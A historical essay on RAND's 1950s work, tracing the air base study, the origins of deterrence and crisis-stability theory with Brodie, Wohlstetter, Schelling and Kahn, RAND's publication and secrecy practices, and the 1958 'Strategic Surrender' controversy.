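The missile forecasts are harder to defend. The Soviet Union was not expected to have an intercontinental missile in production until 1960 or 1961, yet RAND compared the costs of its main options using attacks with 250 or 500 of them. RAND argued that intelligence estimates had often been too low, which is a reason for caution but not evidence for any particular number. The forecasts affected the budget because shelters accounted for about half the $3.4 billion, and RAND would not have recommended them without the missile threat. However, RAND asked the Air Force to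 commit only about $60 million in the first year, mostly for research and preparation, and the rest of the programme could change as more was learned.

### Would SAC have waited to be attacked?

Another criticism is that RAND studied the wrong scenario. If SAC planned to strike as soon as it had warning of a Soviet attack, its bombers might have left before any bombs fell, and their ability to survive a first strike would have mattered less.

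This probably would not have worked as an answer to a sudden attack, because under the old plan the medium bombers had to fly overseas and spend several days there before their first strike. An hour's warning would not have been enough. SAC might have used the plan to strike first if it had known about Soviet preparations several days ahead.

RAND doubted that anyone could count on such early warning. Signs of an attack would be ambiguous, since the Soviets could hide their preparations among routine exercises or call the attack off. Acting on them would mean starting a world war on a guess. RAND also thought that an American decision to strike first would take so much time and consultation that it might leak. These arguments show why relying on a first strike was dangerous, but not what SAC's commanders would have done.

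An American first strike might also have failed. Wohlstetter's team had considered whether the United States could destroy the Soviet bombers at the start of a war and then use its overseas bases safely. They pointed out that the Soviets could protect their bombers in much the same way as SAC, by keeping them deep inside the country, evacuating them on warning and using spare airfields. By the time American bombers had destroyed enough Soviet bombers to make the overseas bases safe, most of the industrial targets would already have been destroyed.

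RAND's most important reply was that a powerful but unprotected SAC would undermine crisis stability by giving the Soviet Union a strong reason to strike first.

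## Deterrence theory and how much of it began at RAND

RAND's warning about an unprotected SAC combined two arguments with different origins. Brodie published the argument for deterrence by retaliation in 1946 while at Yale, five years before he joined RAND. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed the danger of mutual fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). RAND printed the paper, but he wrote it in London while on leave from Yale.

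### Brodie at Yale

Brodie was a 35-year-old specialist in naval warfare in August 1945. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he stopped working on sea power within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and began a book on nuclear strategy. He and four colleagues at Yale's Institute of International Studies had a preliminary draft of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) by 15 February 1946, when Project RAND had barely begun.

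J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, had called it a weapon for aggressors. In his chapter *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946), Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no need to fear retaliation. A country that expected to lose its own cities would gain little by destroying its enemy's a few hours or days earlier. A good chance of retaliation, or even the aggressor's belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack. The military's chief purpose had been to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

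Brodie also saw that the retaliatory force would have to survive an attack. He wanted the bombs and their carriers spread over many remote reservations and stored underground where possible. The force would need its own communications and a commander who could act even if the attack had destroyed the supreme command. He warned that once a war had begun, each side might use the bomb first because it feared the other was about to.

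Brodie had therefore already outlined much of what RAND later studied, but he had not calculated how much of a country's retaliatory force would survive an attack. He thought an aggressor probably could not count on destroying every means of retaliation in one blow, and that having more bombs than the other side would matter relatively little. Both judgements were reasonable before hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles existed, but they made deterrence look fairly easy for any country that took precautions.

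### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

By the late 1950s many prominent people believed that neither superpower would attack because both had hydrogen bombs. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) attributed this belief to Winston Churchill, the diplomat George Kennan and Blackett, the physicist who had worked on depth charges during the war. Blackett had concluded that the West should find out how little effort it needed to keep global war abolished, but Wohlstetter replied that deterrence was not automatic.

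Wohlstetter thought the optimists were counting weapons before an attack instead of after it. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a country with ten thousand missiles. He answered that even if the ten bombers were far apart and in very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving such an attack was about one in a million.

He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

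1. Operate in peacetime at an affordable cost, with few accidents and false alarms.
2. Survive the enemy's attack.
3. Make the decision to retaliate and get the order to the surviving forces.
4. Reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission.
5. Get past the enemy's fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
6. Destroy the targets despite shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

An example with invented numbers shows why one weak point matters. If each of 100 bombers has an 80 percent chance of clearing each hurdle from the second to the sixth, about 33 destroy their targets. If only 10 percent survive the attack and nothing else changes, about 4 do. The country would then need 800 bombers to get back to 33.

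Wohlstetter thought no available weapon did well at every hurdle. Polaris submarines were good at surviving, but an enemy might jam their long-distance communications or destroy the centres that sent their orders. Polaris and Minuteman missiles were small, which limited the decoys and explosive power they could carry. He estimated that five half-megaton warheads could kill half the people in a city of 900,000 that had no shelters, but that it would take about 60 if the city had good blast shelters and perhaps more than a thousand if the shelters were deep in rock.

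He described the decision to attack as a comparison of risks. Soviet leaders might see a surprise attack as safer than defeat in a smaller war, revolts spreading from their satellites, or an American attack. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War. This is the weakest part of his case, because a country's recovery from losses inflicted by an invader does not show that its leaders would choose to risk similar losses.

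### When striking first pays

Schelling (1980) introduces the problem of mutual fear in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, with the example of an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

We can work out the same problem with illustrative losses. Suppose each of two countries loses nothing if there is peace, 50 if it strikes first, 80 if both strike at once, and 100 if its enemy strikes first. Let *p* be the chance that the enemy is going to attack.

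- If the country waits, its expected loss is 100*p*.
- If it strikes, its expected loss is 80*p* + 50(1 − *p*), or 50 + 30*p*.

Striking has the lower expected loss only when 100*p* is greater than 50 + 30*p*, which means that *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. The threshold changes if the country can destroy more of its enemy's forces by striking first, or if the enemy can be sure of retaliating:

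| Outcome | Original case | More effective first strike | Assured retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strikes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Country strikes first | 50 | 20 | 95 |
| Both strike | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Enemy strikes first | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Striking pays if *p* is above | 5/7 | 1/2 | never |

With assured retaliation, the country does no better by striking even if it is certain that an attack is coming.

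Schelling gives a general version of this rule in a footnote. A country should wait as long as *p*/(1 − *p*) is less than the extra loss from wrongly attacking divided by the extra loss from wrongly waiting. In the original case, the extra loss is 50 for wrongly attacking (a loss of 50 instead of 0) and 20 for wrongly waiting (a loss of 100 instead of 80). The ratio is 2.5, so the threshold for *p* is again 5/7.

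Suppose a radar alarm convinces a government that there is a 60 percent chance of attack. In the original case it should wait, because its expected loss is 60 if it waits and 68 if it strikes. With the more effective first strike, the expected loss from striking falls to 56, so the same alarm would be enough to start a war. Crisis stability depends on keeping the probability of attack at which striking first becomes the better choice high for both countries.

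Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, called the threshold the "critical risk". He used it in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) to show that extra weapons can make deterrence less reliable. His example was a plan to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would do little to improve retaliation, because the Soviets could destroy them first, but they would make an American first strike more damaging. In the original case, if the Soviet loss from being struck first rose from 100 to 150, the Soviet threshold would fall from 71 to 42 percent. Soviet leaders would also have more reason to expect an American attack, since the United States would gain more from one. Ellsberg said he was partly trying to formalise points that Wohlstetter had already made.

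### Fear, nerves and false alarms

Schelling wanted to know whether a small chance of attack would grow as each side reacted to the other's fears. In his first model, each player has a fixed chance of attacking against its own interests, through error or irrationality, and both players know these chances. He found that the chances do not build on each other.

For example, suppose both countries have a threshold of 1/2 and each has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake. Both wait, and each knows the other has no reason to attack deliberately. If one country's chance of attacking by mistake were 60 percent, the other would strike in self-defence. The first country would foresee this and strike too. The result is either a deliberate war or no danger beyond that of a mistaken attack.

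Schelling did get a spiral when he assumed that people become more likely to shoot as they become more nervous. He then showed how warning systems could make rational governments behave the same way. A radar operator can mistake a seagull for a bomber, or the reverse. If a government orders its forces to react to weaker evidence, it is less likely to be surprised but more likely to start a war by mistake. Its opponent now faces a higher risk of attack, and so has a reason to react to weaker evidence too.

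Whether the risks level off depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose country A's risk of a mistaken attack rises by one percentage point, and each country's risk then rises by half of any increase in the other's. Each increase is smaller than the last, and A's risk ends up about 1.3 points higher and B's about 0.7 points higher. If each country's risk rose by one and a half times the other's increase, the increases would keep growing. In general, the risks level off if the two countries' response ratios, multiplied together, are less than one.

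Both sides could be safer if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive. Schelling saw that such an agreement would be hard to check, because it would depend on how long commanders will wait to be sure that an attack is real, and nobody can inspect that. He suggested that a rich country might do well to pay for improvements to its opponent's warning system.

Elsewhere in the book he reached conclusions that contradicted ordinary ideas about disarmament. He thought the Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines but should perhaps hope that no such method existed, since hidden missiles on both sides would remove the reason to strike first. He also argued that a limit on missiles might be safer if it were higher. Suppose a country wants 100 missiles left after an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying one. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker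 needs just over 200 missiles if the country starts with 200, more than 800 if it starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800. At the higher levels, a country that secretly built a few extra missiles would gain little. Schelling called this a greatly simplified calculation and did not think it made a strong case for an arms race.

### How the word "stability" reached RAND

In *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), the historian Benjamin Wilson traces how Schelling's and Wohlstetter's arguments came together. Wilson reports that Schelling visited RAND as a consultant in the summer of 1957. Colleagues there recommended a new textbook on game theory, and Schelling spent perhaps a hundred hours reading it. He wrote the paper on surprise attack between February and April 1958, apparently without knowing about RAND's work on protecting bombers.

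Schelling had trained as an economist in the tradition of John Maynard Keynes, building models in which national income and spending adjust to each other until they settle. Wilson shows that the mathematics of the warning-system model closely matches those earlier models, including the test for whether a disturbance dies away. Wilson thinks Schelling's idea of stability came from them, though Schelling himself never saw a connection.

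RAND circulated the paper that spring. In May 1958 Wohlstetter used the word "stability" in his notes for a lecture. In September he began a sentence in a draft of his article with "The balance is unstable", crossed out "unstable", and wrote that it took great ingenuity to devise "a stable equilibrium". Schelling came to RAND in late summer for a year, and by December he was defining a balance as stable if neither side, by striking first, could destroy the other's ability to strike back. Brodie, who had not mentioned stability in 1946, quoted this definition in *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959), which he wrote at RAND.

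Wilson concludes that Schelling's idea of stability was originally separate from the idea of a protected retaliatory force, and that Wohlstetter and others used it to justify policies they already favoured. Other scholars disagree. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the doctrine of stability grew fairly naturally out of concern about vulnerable forces. Wilson's evidence is convincing on where the word "stability" and the mathematics came from, but RAND had already warned that an unprotected SAC would tempt the Soviets to attack, so Trachtenberg is probably right that the doctrine grew out of that worry. The model's origin in economics is a reason not to treat it as the only rational way to think about nuclear war, but it does not make the model wrong.

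### Cities, forces and shelters

RAND's strategists disagreed about what a retaliatory force should aim at. Schelling reasoned that a weapon that can only kill people gives its owner no reason to strike first, while one that can destroy enemy missiles and bombers is most useful before they are launched. By this logic, threatening cities is safer than threatening forces, even though carrying out the threat would be far worse.

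Marshall and the political scientist William Kaufmann instead worked on "counterforce" strategy, which meant attacking the enemy's forces. Its main attraction was that, if deterrence failed, destroying bombers on the ground would keep them from reaching American cities. Wohlstetter saw some value in this because, if a war began by accident, the enemy's first wave might be small and badly organised, and a quick counterattack could disrupt the next one. But he warned that a force that could strike first and not survive an attack would look like preparation for aggression.

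The dispute over civil defence was partly about its purpose. Wohlstetter treated it as insurance. He thought that if a war started by accident, counterattacks, air defences and shelters together might raise the number of American survivors from 50 million to 120 million. Herman Kahn wanted more from it. By then he had spent eleven years studying weapons and strategy and had advised the government's civil defence office, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's introduction to his work. In *On Thermonuclear War* he argued that a country could survive a nuclear war and recover, and that its preparations would greatly affect how many people died.

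This belief was important to Kahn's classification of deterrence. Type I deterrence meant preventing a direct attack on the United States. Type II meant preventing serious provocations short of that, by making the Soviets believe the United States might respond with a nuclear first strike. Type III used limited responses to discourage lesser provocations. A Type II threat is hard to believe unless the country making it expects to survive the retaliation, so shelters would help make it credible.

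Ellsberg objected to Type II deterrence and noted that it could conflict with Type I. In the illustrative example, if the American loss from striking first fell from 50 to 20, a Type II threat would be more believable, but an American strike would be justified once the chance of a Soviet attack reached 1/2, instead of 5/7. The Soviets could work this out and would have more reason to fear an American attack.

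Shelters would lower the threshold if they saved more people when the United States struck first than when it did not. This is plausible because a government planning an attack could send people to the shelters in advance. If shelters halved the loss in every case, the threshold would stay at 5/7. Kahn's critics therefore had a stronger case against combining shelters with a first-strike threat than against shelters alone.

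The strategists also differed over limited war. Wohlstetter wanted better conventional forces. He knew of no convincing evidence that small nuclear weapons would favour a defender if both sides used them, and he feared that a fast-moving nuclear battle would leave decisions to local commanders and lead to general war. Schelling agreed that a limited war could get out of control but thought this danger could be useful. At RAND in early 1959 he developed the idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance". An enemy might not believe a government's threat to start a nuclear war deliberately, but the government could take steps that created a risk of nuclear war, say one in twenty, which neither side could fully control.

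During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling advised President Kennedy's staff that any limited use of nuclear weapons should aim to impress Soviet leaders with the risk of general war. This advice assumes that a government can judge roughly how much risk it is creating. His own warning-system model gives a reason to doubt that, because in the model the final risk depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Wilson thinks Schelling was confident because he had learned as an economist to expect a stable system to recover from a shock.

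### Did the theorists assume too much rationality?

By the mid-1960s critics were attacking the theorists' methods and their assumptions about leaders. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz accused the "new civilian militarists" of playing intellectual games with nuclear war. Philip Green, a political scientist, argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that deterrence theorists were presenting political and moral judgements as science. Anatol Rapoport, himself a game theorist, criticised strategic thinking in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). In a review, Schelling reduced Rapoport's book to two claims, that strategic thinking is bad and that game theory is to blame. He rejected both, but since he was under attack himself, his summary may well leave out the book's best arguments.

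Wilson's research supports Schelling on game theory, which the historian Lawrence Freedman calls the exemplary method of the formal strategists. In Schelling's basic model, peace is the best outcome for both sides, so neither has a reason to attack unless it thinks the other is likely to. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, to which many writers have compared the nuclear standoff, where each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. Schelling turned to the warning-system model because the basic model had not produced the spiral he was looking for.

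The objection about rationality is that leaders in a crisis may be frightened, badly informed or indifferent to losses that the theorists thought would deter them, and it does not depend on game theory. Schelling could answer that he had allowed for irrational attacks from the start and regarded accidental war as the main problem of deterrence. Ellsberg pointed out that American estimates of Soviet thinking might be badly wrong, Soviet leaders might act on impulse, and subordinates might act without orders. He concluded that the United States should make attacking look much worse than waiting, so that moderate errors would not change the decision.

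The illustrative losses support this reply. If a country sees a 20 percent chance of attack, its average loss is 20 if it waits, 56 if it strikes in the original case, and 96 if it strikes when retaliation is assured. A leader would have to make a much larger mistake to strike when retaliation is assured.

The reply is less convincing for leaders with unusual aims. Brodie had admitted in 1946 that desperate or irresponsible men might again rule powerful states, but he hoped that at least their military supporters would see that aggression would bring heavy losses. The theory also gave no reliable way to measure *p*, one government's guess about what people in another government will do. Most of RAND's staff shared a view of Soviet leaders, so an error in their guesses might have gone unchallenged.

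### What began at RAND

| Idea | Author and place | RAND's part |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces must avert nuclear war by being able to retaliate | Brodie, Yale, 1946 | Spread it |
| The retaliatory force must survive an attack | Brodie, Yale, 1946, in outline | Refined it with detailed calculations |
| Deterrence is not automatic, and a force must clear six hurdles | Wohlstetter, RAND, 1958 | Originated it |
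| Mutual fear can raise the risk of war through warning systems | Schelling, London, 1958 | Printed and spread it |
| A balance is stable when both sides can retaliate after an attack | Schelling and Wohlstetter, RAND, late 1958 | Originated this formulation |
| A threat can leave something to chance | Schelling, RAND, 1959 | Originated it |
| Deterrence has three types | Kahn, RAND, by 1960 | Originated it |

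RAND's strongest claim to credit for deterrence theory is that it turned Brodie's general argument about retaliation into specific requirements that analysts could test. A professor without access to secret data on bases and weapons probably could not have done the same.

Colleagues also helped improve the work. In RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Harry Rowen thank more than thirty people for criticism and advice, including Brodie, Schelling, Kaufmann and Marshall. Such lists are partly a courtesy, but Wohlstetter's drafts from 1958 show him taking up a colleague's idea within weeks.

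Schelling's work is the hardest to credit to RAND's permanent staff and long-term funding. He had visited for only one summer before he wrote the paper, and he had learned his methods at a university. RAND invited him, suggested reading, printed his paper and then gave him a year among people who knew how bombers and missiles worked. That year produced the definition of stability that other strategists adopted, and *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 1960) already reported a widespread change in thinking about arms control.

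## Secrecy and the freedom to publish

Schelling could publish his work on surprise attack because it contained no secrets, but RAND's evidence about SAC's bases contained many, so the public saw it years later or not at all. People who admire RAND's freedom to publish usually mean the freedom to print work that anyone can read and criticise. RAND's analysts were also free to show drafts to colleagues and to take findings to people in government who could act on them.

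Some RAND projects reached both the Air Force and the public. Burton Klein's group, which argued against planning weapons development in detail, prepared two classified briefings for the Air Force, and according to Hounshell, Klein's article in *Fortune* contained the essence of both. Wohlstetter's team received plenty of criticism inside RAND and briefed the Air Force on its air base study for a year, but could not show the study to the public.

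### What RAND printed and who could read it

RAND sorted its writing into series, and the letter before a document's number gave a rough idea of its readers.

| Series | What it contained | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports (R) | Major findings and final research | The sponsor, and the public if nothing was secret |
| Research memoranda (RM) | Working papers on current results | "Appropriate audiences" |
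| Papers (P) | Authors' own work, as distinct from sponsored research | Anyone |
| Documents (D) | Drafts and internal discussion | RAND's staff and consultants |

RAND's catalogue defines reports in its entry for the air base study by Wohlstetter and colleagues, and research memoranda in its entry for a bibliography, *Publications of the Social Science Department, the Rand Corporation, 1948-1967* (Graham and Breese, 1967). The description of papers comes from a notice in *Early RAND* (Digby, 2001), according to which RAND had not formally reviewed or edited them. This implies that RAND did review its reports and memoranda, but the wording is from 2001 and the practice may have been looser in the 1950s.

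Criticism of RAND's internal documents came from colleagues. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, February 1954) described its findings as tentative and "somewhat primitive". Its cover reserved it for RAND's use and prohibited citing it in outside publications or even in letters. *The Story of SDD* (Marzocco, 1956), from RAND's training project for the Air Force, carried a similar warning and a note that its author might change or withdraw it. Rules like these made it safer for analysts to try out ideas on paper, since a general or a reporter was less likely to mistake those ideas for RAND's advice.

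RAND's staff wrote many internal documents meant only for one another. Wohlstetter and Hoffman's was number 2270, and Kahn's July 1958 paper on shelters was number 5392. If RAND numbered them in order, its staff wrote about 700 a year. Research memoranda went from number 1237 in April 1954 to number 1781 in October 1956, or about 220 a year, roughly a third as many. Some of the internal documents stayed private for decades. RAND (2021) published one for its historical interest only after checking it and getting any government approval it needed.

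Security classification was a separate control that could apply to any series except one meant for the public. Analysts with a clearance could read the secret material their work required, but could not share it with anyone who lacked one. RAND (1956) marked memorandum 1781 Confidential and warned on the cover that the law prohibited revealing its contents to an unauthorised person. Readers also needed RAND's permission to quote it. By contrast, a later printing of *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957), also a research memorandum, had no limit on distribution.

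Classified work could still lead to a published book. Memorandum 1781 was intended as a chapter in a general theory of air power in the atomic age. That sounds very much like Brodie's *Strategy in the Missile Age*, which anyone could buy three years later. But outsiders could not know how much work remained classified. RAND kept one index for its unclassified publications and a separate two-volume index for the classified ones, so a scholar with the public index would not have learned even the titles of the secret work.

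### The air base study and "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

The air base study influenced policy through official briefings rather than publication. LeMay, who ran SAC, resisted the recommendations, and Prasad and Schneider think he feared losing control of his bombers to the rest of the Air Force. They write that Wohlstetter went around him to Defense Secretary Charles Wilson and General Nathan Twining, who eventually accepted the recommendations in full. They call Twining chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but he was the Air Force's chief of staff in 1953 and 1954 and became chairman only in 1957, so they have either the title or the timing slightly wrong.

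Unlike journal readers, Wilson and Twining could order changes, and their staffs could check RAND's figures against their own. But everyone who judged the study had a stake in the Air Force or in RAND, and a university physicist who doubted the assumptions about Soviet bombers had no chance to say so.

Outsiders could read about the study by 1966 at the latest, when Bruce Smith discussed it at length in his history of RAND. RAND now offers the report itself to the public, but the catalogue entry does not say when it was declassified. Outsiders may therefore have waited as long as twelve years for the details. By then the Air Force had bought intercontinental missiles, and the original choice of bomber bases was in the past.

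The public got the general argument sooner. Wohlstetter and Hoffman first studied how to defend SAC against intercontinental missiles in the autumn of 1953. Their internal document concluded that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would not work against such missiles, including some that Wohlstetter's own team recommended two months later. RAND developed the point in its secret report of 1956, and "The Delicate Balance of Terror" made it public. Wohlstetter finished that as a RAND paper in late 1958 and published it in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. By then the idea had been inside RAND and the government for five years.

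Writing for the public may have improved Wohlstetter's argument. He could not publish RAND's estimates of how many bombers would survive an attack, so he had to explain in general terms what any retaliatory force must be able to do. The list of six hurdles comes from the public version.

The same restriction made the article hard to criticise. Readers could follow and even fault its logic, but they could not tell whether SAC's position was as bad as Wohlstetter implied. This mattered in the 1960 election. Hounshell writes that RAND's research and several of its researchers helped shape John F. Kennedy's position on defence, especially his claim of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, which Hounshell calls "trumped-up". Voters could not see the intelligence that might have corrected that claim.

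### Kahn's shelters and *On Thermonuclear War*

Kahn's work on civil defence went from secret studies to a book on public sale in about three years. In May 1957 RAND held a conference on protecting people and military targets from nuclear attack, and that year Kahn began directing a study of civil defence. When Hounshell wrote in 1997, both the conference proceedings and the study's report were still classified. The July 1958 document on shelters was Kahn's own paper from the conference. Papers in the documents series were supposed to stay within RAND, but this one circulated outside the Air Force, which apparently displeased Larry Henderson, a research manager.

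RAND did not formally endorse its two most famous contributions to the public debate. Princeton University Press published Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. RAND had already issued parts of it as research memoranda and papers, but Hounshell notes that the book was not an official RAND product. Kahn could therefore tell the public that a country might survive a nuclear war, and RAND could say that he was speaking for himself. "The Delicate Balance of Terror" had a similar status because a RAND paper was its author's own work.

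Having Kahn publish through a university protected everyone to some extent. RAND did not have to settle its internal disagreements before he could publish, and the Air Force did not have to defend him. The arrangement also makes RAND's openness harder to judge, since letting an employee publish this way takes less courage than putting the institution's name on an unpopular book. RAND had put its name on such a book in 1958, by the sociologist Paul Kecskemeti.

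### The "Strategic Surrender" affair

Kecskemeti belonged to RAND's social science division. His *Strategic Surrender*, published by Stanford University Press as a RAND research study, was mostly a history of how the Second World War ended. *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (American Diplomacy, 2004) reports that he began the project under President Truman and finished it only in 1958 because he worked on it part-time. In a magazine review also titled *Strategic Surrender*, Amrine (1958) counted 184 of the book's 258 pages on the surrenders of France, Italy, Germany and Japan.

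Kecskemeti defined surrender as an agreement between winner and loser to skip the last round of fighting. The loser gives up forces that could still do some damage, so it has something to bargain with. France used its fleet and its remaining forces to keep part of its sovereignty in 1940. Even in the last days of the war in Europe, Germany's caretaker government delayed long enough for 2.5 to 3 million soldiers and civilians to escape the Soviet advance. Kecskemeti thought the Allies ignored this bargaining power when they demanded unconditional surrender. If the winner refuses to deal with any existing government, there may be nobody left with the authority to surrender.

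Only thirteen pages dealt with the future. In them, Kecskemeti considered whether one country might become able to destroy all of another's significant forces in a first strike. The weaker country might then surrender without a fight. He did not name the United States or the Soviet Union.

On 8 August 1958 Thomas Phillips, a retired general who wrote on military affairs for the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, reported that three nonprofit agencies were studying the aftermath of a nuclear attack for the Defense Department, and that one of them was studying when surrender would be advisable. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had been Secretary of the Air Force and hoped to become president, put the article into the Congressional Record. He wanted evidence that President Eisenhower had neglected the country's defences, and cared little about the surrender studies themselves. Eisenhower was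 reportedly furious and had officials search the Pentagon for the source.

Reporters and senators soon settled on Kecskemeti's book, whose title seemed to fit. RAND answered that the book did not "deal with any hypothetical US surrender". But that November Phillips explained in a letter, *More About Strategic Surrender*, that he had meant a different study, by an agency he had not identified. He had mentioned RAND's book only as a sign of how some people were thinking. He also revealed that a senior Air Force general had drawn his attention to the studies, so RAND's trouble began within the service that paid for most of its work.

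It is unclear whether anybody was studying an American surrender. American Diplomacy concludes that the government sponsored no such study, and the White House told the Senate that no public money had gone to one. Phillips had an obvious interest in defending his story, but he could cite a press report in which a senator described a Defense Department official's account of a broader study of all-out war, which had included the conditions in which either country might be forced to surrender. Most likely, somebody had considered the question as part of a larger study and nobody had planned a surrender.

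Richard Russell, a Democrat from Georgia, proposed amending a spending bill to bar the government from paying any person or company to study when or how the United States should surrender. The amendment also cut off the salary of any official who proposed or commissioned such a study. Leverett Saltonstall of Massachusetts tried without success to tell the Senate what the book actually contained. Styles Bridges of New Hampshire wanted the government to dismiss employees who took part in surrender studies, which he considered a Communist technique for softening up the country.

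Several senators disliked the amendment but saw no safe way to oppose it. Voting against it would make them look willing to surrender, but voting for it would suggest that the government really had been planning to surrender. Richard Neuberger of Oregon asked whether the Senate would also have to ban painting the White House green if a newspaper reported such a plan. The Senate passed the amendment by 88 votes to 2, and Time called it "the year's silliest issue".

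The ban became section 1602 of *Public Law 85-766* (1958), dated 27 August, less than three weeks after Phillips's article. It was still in force when FindLaw updated its copy of the law in January 2024.

According to RAND's account of the book, the law would not have prohibited *Strategic Surrender*. But US Code's *Study or plan of surrender; use of appropriations* (2016) covers anyone who "proposes" a study as well as anyone who pays for it, which gave officials a personal reason to avoid the subject. An official who wanted to know how the United States could end a nuclear war it was losing might well have decided not to ask. Even Amrine, who admired the book, declined to discuss whether the Pentagon should plan for surrender, partly to avoid "further stirring up the animals".

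Prasad and Schneider report that RAND's managers realised a deliberate misreading of their work could threaten future funding, and that from then on they had to consider domestic politics. According to Prasad and Schneider, the affair and a later dispute over a report on the New York police made RAND more conservative about what it released. This is plausible, but Prasad and Schneider do not name a study that RAND changed or held back because of the Senate. "The Delicate Balance of Terror" appeared only five months after the vote, and Kahn's book followed in 1960. RAND's managers were also already worried about how outsiders would react, since Henderson's objection to Kahn's shelter paper was not a result of the affair. Kahn recorded it two weeks before Phillips's article.

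### What openness and secrecy were worth

Open publication helped RAND hire academics who might want to return to a university. By 1962 Richard Bellman had written about 75 unclassified research memoranda and 250 papers at RAND, and most of the papers appeared in journals or other open publications. He would have had much less reason to give up tenure at Stanford for a laboratory that kept his mathematics secret. Herbert Dinerstein's *War and the Soviet Union* (1959) and his other writings helped him get a post at Johns Hopkins. Robert Tucker and Myron Rush, who also studied Soviet politics for RAND, became professors at Princeton and Cornell.

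Outside criticism was more useful in some fields than in others. Any mathematician could check one of Bellman's proofs. Rapoport and Green could criticize deterrence theory because it had been published, but they did so too late to affect the original work. Most people who might have challenged the estimates of how many bombers would survive an attack could not see them.

In return for keeping secrets, RAND got information that no university could offer. Augenstein's missile report depended on secret warhead data, and the air base study relied on the Air Force's plans for its bombers. RAND's analysts also had to know the government's plans before they could urge it, in a 1959 memorandum on military posture, to build protected missiles faster than it intended.

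For the work on bomber bases, this access mattered far more than the freedom to publish. Wohlstetter and his colleagues reached their main conclusions, argued over them and briefed them to the Air Force before any of it was public. Publication spread the ideas and probably made the general argument clearer, but internal circulation did more to develop them. A new institute could circulate its work internally in the same way without publishing it.

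Open work played a larger part in creating the theory of stability. In 1957, Schelling studied a game theory textbook at RAND's suggestion. It was probably *Games and Decisions* by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, which came out that year. According to Hounshell, its bibliography shows that they relied heavily on RAND's work. If this was the book, the results that RAND's mathematicians had published helped Schelling learn game theory months before he wrote his paper on surprise attack.

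## Official demand, other sources and RAND's imitators

Luce and Raiffa could draw on RAND's mathematics within a few years because game theorists wanted it. Governments often took longer to use RAND's ideas. Officials may delay because an idea costs too much or does not work yet, though admirers treat the delay as evidence that RAND was ahead of its time. When officials act quickly, they may already have been planning something similar.

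### How far ahead was RAND?

The table compares RAND's first clear statement of each idea with its first official use. Second-strike capability has two rows because officials accepted the aim long before they protected missiles to achieve it.

| Idea | First clear RAND statement | Who had asked | First official use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | May 1946 | General LeMay | 1956, contract with Lockheed for a reconnaissance satellite | 10 |
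| Systems analysis | 1947 | RAND itself, under its general contract | 1961, McNamara's Pentagon | 14 |
| Vulnerability of bomber bases | 1953 | The Air Staff, in 1951 | Early 1954, revised basing plan | About 1 |
| Long-range missile | February 1954 | General Arnold had wanted one since 1945 | 1955, Air Force missile programme | 1 |
| Second-strike capability as an aim | 1953 | The Air Staff, indirectly, through the base study | January 1948, a presidential commission | 5 years before RAND |
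| Protection for American missiles | 1956 | The Air Force's director of plans | About 1960, underground silos for the Atlas missile | About 4 |

Several of these figures depend on the choice of dates. According to RAND's anniversary volume, the Air Force took charge of American satellite work in 1948 and had RAND manage it, which would make the delay two years. The delay would be fourteen years if measured to the first successful spy satellite, in 1960. RAND had also compared rockets with ramjets as strategic weapons in one of its earliest studies, so its lead on missiles could be several years longer.

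Arnold, the Air Force's commander, wanted long-range missiles before RAND existed. About four months before Germany's defeat, he told his senior officers that intercontinental missiles would come to dominate war. According to American Heritage, the officers, all pilots, listened in stunned silence. Arnold's scientific advisers, led by Theodore von Kármán, then reported that such missiles were not far off. Augenstein's contribution in 1954 was to show that engineers could soon build a useful one.

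Systems analysis took the longest to gain official adoption, partly because the Air Force, RAND's main client, rejected some of it. Hounshell notes that the Air Force turned down a method RAND's economists had developed for planning military budgets by programme. RAND's methods had been available for years when McNamara took office and adopted this one for the whole Defense Department. His background made him receptive to them. He had worked in the Army Air Forces' statistical control office during the war and already trusted numbers, and he read Hitch and McKean's book closely just before taking office.

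### Satellites and the Navy

LeMay asked for the 1946 satellite report because the Navy was ahead. Its Bureau of Aeronautics had been building on the ideas of Wernher von Braun and other captured German rocket engineers since 1945, so RAND was not the first American group to take satellites seriously. LeMay wanted the Air Force to control operations in space, and a feasibility study helped him make that claim without committing the service to pay for a satellite.

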